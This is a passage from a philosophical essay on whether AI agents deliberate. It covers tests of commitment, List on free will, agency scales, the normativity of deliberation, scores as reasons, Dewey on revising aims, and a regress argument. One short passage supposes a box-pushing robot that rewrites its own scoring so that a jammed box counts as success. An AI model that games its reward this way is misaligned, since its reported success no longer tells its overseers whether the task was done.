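Keshet also mentions that a model may say people ought to keep promises and later defend breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a way to test for commitments that doesn't require knowing what a system's internal states mean. The experimenter sets a goal, then changes the system's limitations, such as its memory or the information it has, to make the goal harder or easier to achieve. If the system keeps doing as well as its limitations allow, changing its strategy where necessary, it is committed to the goal to that extent.

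Suppose one vegan would eat meat if she were very hungry and nothing else were available, while another would refuse it even if she were starving on an island. The second has the stronger commitment if everything that would make her give in would also make the first give in, but not the other way round. Some commitments can't be ranked this way. For example, one person might eat meat only when a restaurant has nothing else, and another only to avoid offending a host.

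Fleig-Goldstein concludes that language models have real but limited commitments. When a user told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 is 7, it might agree and apologise, while GPT-4 still answered 6. Some image generators draw an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologise, and draw another. These examples illustrate the test, but a serious study would need to vary the pressure systematically.

He accepts that a smart toaster would be weakly committed to toasting if it ordered bread whenever it ran out, and that even a stream that flows round an obstacle might qualify. Keshet would presumably say that this has little to do with commitment, since a stream has no point of view. The test also doesn't show whether a system deliberates, because how firmly a system holds to a goal is separate from how it chooses what to do. The stream changes course without simulating anything, and a planner could compare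 its options perfectly and then abandon its goal at the first difficulty.

### Free will and consciousness

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) sets three requirements for free will. The system must act on something like beliefs and goals, have alternatives to choose from, and control its actions through those beliefs and goals. By control, he means that a state such as an intention makes the difference to what happens. For example, if List didn't intend to vote yes, he wouldn't raise his arm, and if he had that intention in similar circumstances, he would. The Sokoban experiments tested something similar by changing the plan in the network's memory and seeing whether the agent took another route.

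List thinks a deterministic computer can have alternatives because what is possible depends on the level of description. The state of every logic gate, taken together, allows only one next state, but many arrangements of the gates fit the same description of what the system believes and wants, and they may lead to different actions. He thinks we should attribute free will to a system if its behaviour is best explained by treating it as an agent that makes choices.

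List doesn't attribute free will to a chess computer, because we can describe it equally well as a device that turns each position into the next one. This argument is less convincing for a strong engine. Nobody can write out what it does in every position, and the natural summary of its behaviour is that it picks the move with the best prospects. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the program's objective to describe the device, we may not have removed choice from the description.

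Free will in List's sense is different from deliberation, whoever is right about chess. His chess computer simulates and compares its moves, so it can meet the four conditions without having free will. He also allows an agent to evaluate its options quickly and by instinct, so an agent could have free will without simulating anything. He separates free will from moral responsibility, which also requires the ability to think about right and wrong. Many animals may have free will but not moral responsibility.

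Chai and Railton propose seven scales for agency instead of a single threshold. The scales measure how well a system represents its surroundings and possible actions, pursues goals, predicts the value of its actions, decides, plans, learns, and acts without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef scores low but is still an agent to some degree. The four conditions require some of the first five capacities, but not learning or acting without outside control. So a chess program that has stopped learning and moves only when someone presses a button can still deliberate about its move.

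Deliberation may also require consciousness. Hambly (2025), in *Practical Deliberation is Normative*, defines deliberation as a conscious, voluntary activity aimed at making up one's mind. This fits ordinary usage. Someone who sleeps on a job offer and wakes up with an answer wouldn't say that she had deliberated all night. But if we learned that her brain had worked through both jobs and compared them while she slept, the only reason left not to call this deliberation would be that she wasn't aware of it.

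Chai and Railton distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences such as pain or the sight of red, from access consciousness, which is representing one's own mental states and using them to guide thought and action. They see little reason to think that present AI agents have phenomenal consciousness. A planner that detects that its predictions are unreliable and gathers more information has something like access consciousness. Access consciousness could clearly improve deliberation, but it is hard to say what phenomenal consciousness would add to a comparison of options. List also treats consciousness as separate from free will, since he can conceive of a being that chooses and controls its actions without experiencing anything.

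### Asking what one ought to do

Hambly defends the view that deliberation necessarily involves normative concepts, such as *reason*, *ought* or *best*. On a widely held version of this view, anyone deliberating about what to do is deliberating about what she ought to do. A deliberator brings to mind considerations that bear on her options, and for Hambly a consideration bears on an option by being a reason for or against it. Someone who meditates until an answer occurs to her is also trying to settle what to do, but she isn't deliberating.

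One critic, Derek Baker, notes that people often ask instead what they *want* to do. Hambly replies that they are treating their wants as reasons. A person choosing between law school and a job in philosophy can't deliberate by considering what Napoleon would do in her place, because she doesn't think the answer is relevant. Hambly sees no way to explain relevance here without mentioning reasons.

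Another critic, Matthew Silverstein, describes someone who has judged that she ought to have lunch at home tomorrow but hasn't yet begun to decide where to eat. He thinks she can then weigh the options without using any normative concept, much as people weigh evidence to believe what is true. Hambly imagines her making two lists, one of everything that bears on whether she *ought* to eat at a certain restaurant and one of everything that bears on *whether to* eat there. Both would contain the same items, such as the low price and the short walk.

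The lists show that the two questions draw on the same facts, but not that she has to classify those facts as reasons. A small child can keep away from a stove because it is hot without having the concept of a reason. Hambly also says that Silverstein hasn't explained what weighing would be if it weren't weighing reasons. It could be what a chess program does when it compares moves by how likely they are to lead to a win, and winning is not a normative concept.

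Hambly would probably not call that deliberation, which on Hambly's account involves deciding between competing ends and differs from working out the means to an end. But this distinction would also exclude Aristotle's doctor, who deliberates only about how to heal. The disagreement is therefore partly about which activity to call deliberation.

A conclusion about what one ought to do may also leave open what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, imagines two communities with different normative concepts. One community's concept favours killing one person to save five, and the other's favours letting the five die. Both could know everything about how each concept applies and still disagree about what to do. Hambly also accepts that judging and deciding can differ, since people sometimes do what they believe they ought not to.

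### Whether a score can be a reason

Programs compare numbers, which may seem quite unlike weighing reasons. Paakkunainen (2017), in *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?*, describes reasons as premises in good practical reasoning, the considerations a well-informed person takes into account when she deliberates well. In the box robot's first room, "pushing east would jam the box" fits this description much better than "pushing east scores −0.10". Someone who asks why the robot didn't push east would learn little more from the score than that the robot rated the push badly.

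The score is more like a verdict about which option is best, and the predictions behind it are more like reasons. When the robot considers walking round, reaching the target counts for it and the six steps count against it, each with a definite weight. If the penalty per step were 0.30 instead of 0.05, walking round would total −0.80 and pushing east −0.60, so the robot would push east. It would make the same predictions but give them different weights. A robot with only a stored total couldn't adjust the weights this way.

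According to Fleig-Goldstein, Butlin makes a similar distinction. Butlin thinks that reinforcement learning without a world model is enough for minimal agency, and that reinforcement learning with one is enough for acting for a reason. If that is right, a program can act for a reason without having the concept of a reason.

The robot still can't consider whether steps should matter at all. Hambly argues that people can step back from their desires and evaluate them, and that without this ability they would not deliberate, but only reason about how to satisfy their strongest desire of the moment. Broome says in *Practical reason* that philosophers often fuse two meanings of "practical reason", one concerning rationality and the other normativity. A robot that gives up on the box because the steps lower its score by 0.30 may be choosing rationally, given its scoring, but its calculation is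 irrelevant to whether anyone has good reason to care that much about six steps.

### Remaking aims

Dewey thought deliberation should be able to change the aims it started with. At the end of his chapter in *Human Nature and Conduct*, he calls deliberation irrational to the degree that a fixed end keeps a person from foreseeing anything except what helps her achieve it, and rational to the degree that forethought "flexibly remakes old aims and habits". Because he writes of degrees, deliberation with a fixed aim is worse on his account but is still deliberation. His complaint is partly about prediction, since someone with a fixed aim may never notice what else her plan would do.

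Suppose the driverless van has to make its deliveries as fast as possible, and the fastest route passes a school just as the children are leaving. To remake its aim, the van would first need a world model that predicts more than arrival times. MuZero might fail here, because its hidden states can leave out anything that doesn't affect the score. Then the predicted children would have to matter to the van in a way its current score doesn't capture. Finally, the van would have to change its aim because of this prediction, perhaps to delivering quickly without driving past schools at that hour. It should have kept the old aim if it had predicted an empty street.

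Being able to rewrite a score isn't enough. If the box robot could choose its own scoring, it could award itself 1 for a jammed box and succeed every time. A change of aim has to depend on what the outcomes would be like, not on which aim is easiest to achieve.

One could object that the van needs some standard for judging whether the new aim is better. If that standard is fixed, the van has only found out what its real aim implies and hasn't remade its aims. Dewey would answer that the van doesn't need a single overriding standard. In his account, several tendencies compete, and a reasonable choice combines them in a way that changes each of them. A van that cared about speed, safety and quiet could let each of these aims modify the others. It isn't clear that people do anything more than this when they revise their goals.

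Chai and Railton write that humans set most of the goals of AI agents, which can form only plans and sub-goals, whereas animals and people also change their final goals. They see externally set goals as a feature of today's systems, not of agency in general. A language model asked to plan the van's route might well mention the school and suggest a different aim. To count this as Dewey's kind of revision, we would need evidence that the prediction caused the change and that the model wasn't just repeating familiar advice.

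### Weighing reasons without picturing anything

The four conditions may also be too demanding. Hambly's diner can compare a cheap restaurant nearby with an expensive one further away without imagining a meal at either. A woman deciding whether to lend her brother money may think mainly about the time he lent her some. That reason is about the past, so she doesn't have to predict what he will do with the loan. Both people seem to be deliberating without running a world model forward.

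The diner doesn't have to simulate paying less, because she can read the price off the menu without working out any sequence of states. The first condition is therefore better read as describing only one kind of deliberation, the kind Dewey had in mind, which matters when an agent doesn't yet know where its options lead. The other conditions still have close equivalents in her case. She can be wrong about the price, looking at one menu shouldn't settle the matter, and a different price should be able to change her choice.

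A more general challenge is to the idea that acting rationally requires deliberating first. Gilbert Ryle made the classic argument against a view like this in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder later made a similar one about acting for reasons. Applied to deliberation, the argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a person acts rationally only if she has first deliberated about what to do.
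2. Deliberating is itself something she does, and she can do it rationally or irrationally.
3. So before she can deliberate rationally, she has to deliberate about deliberating.
4. The same applies to that earlier deliberation, and to the one before it, without end.
5. She could therefore never begin, and nobody would ever act rationally.

People do act rationally, so the assumption in step 1 is false. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road acts for a good reason without considering alternatives. The argument doesn't refute the four conditions, because they test whether a system has deliberated and don't imply that every rational act needs deliberation. It also doesn't show that deliberation is useless or rare.

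The threat of a regress limits what else we can require of deliberation. A system that always had to deliberate about how to deliberate would never start, like a planner that must check whether each check is worthwhile before making it. AlphaZero avoids this because its policy suggests moves without deliberating. Keshet's requirement that an agent endorse its conclusion leads to the same regress if endorsing is a further act that the agent must endorse in turn. Keshet can stop the regress by saying that some endorsements need no further endorsement, but he would then have to explain what makes those endorsements the agent's own.
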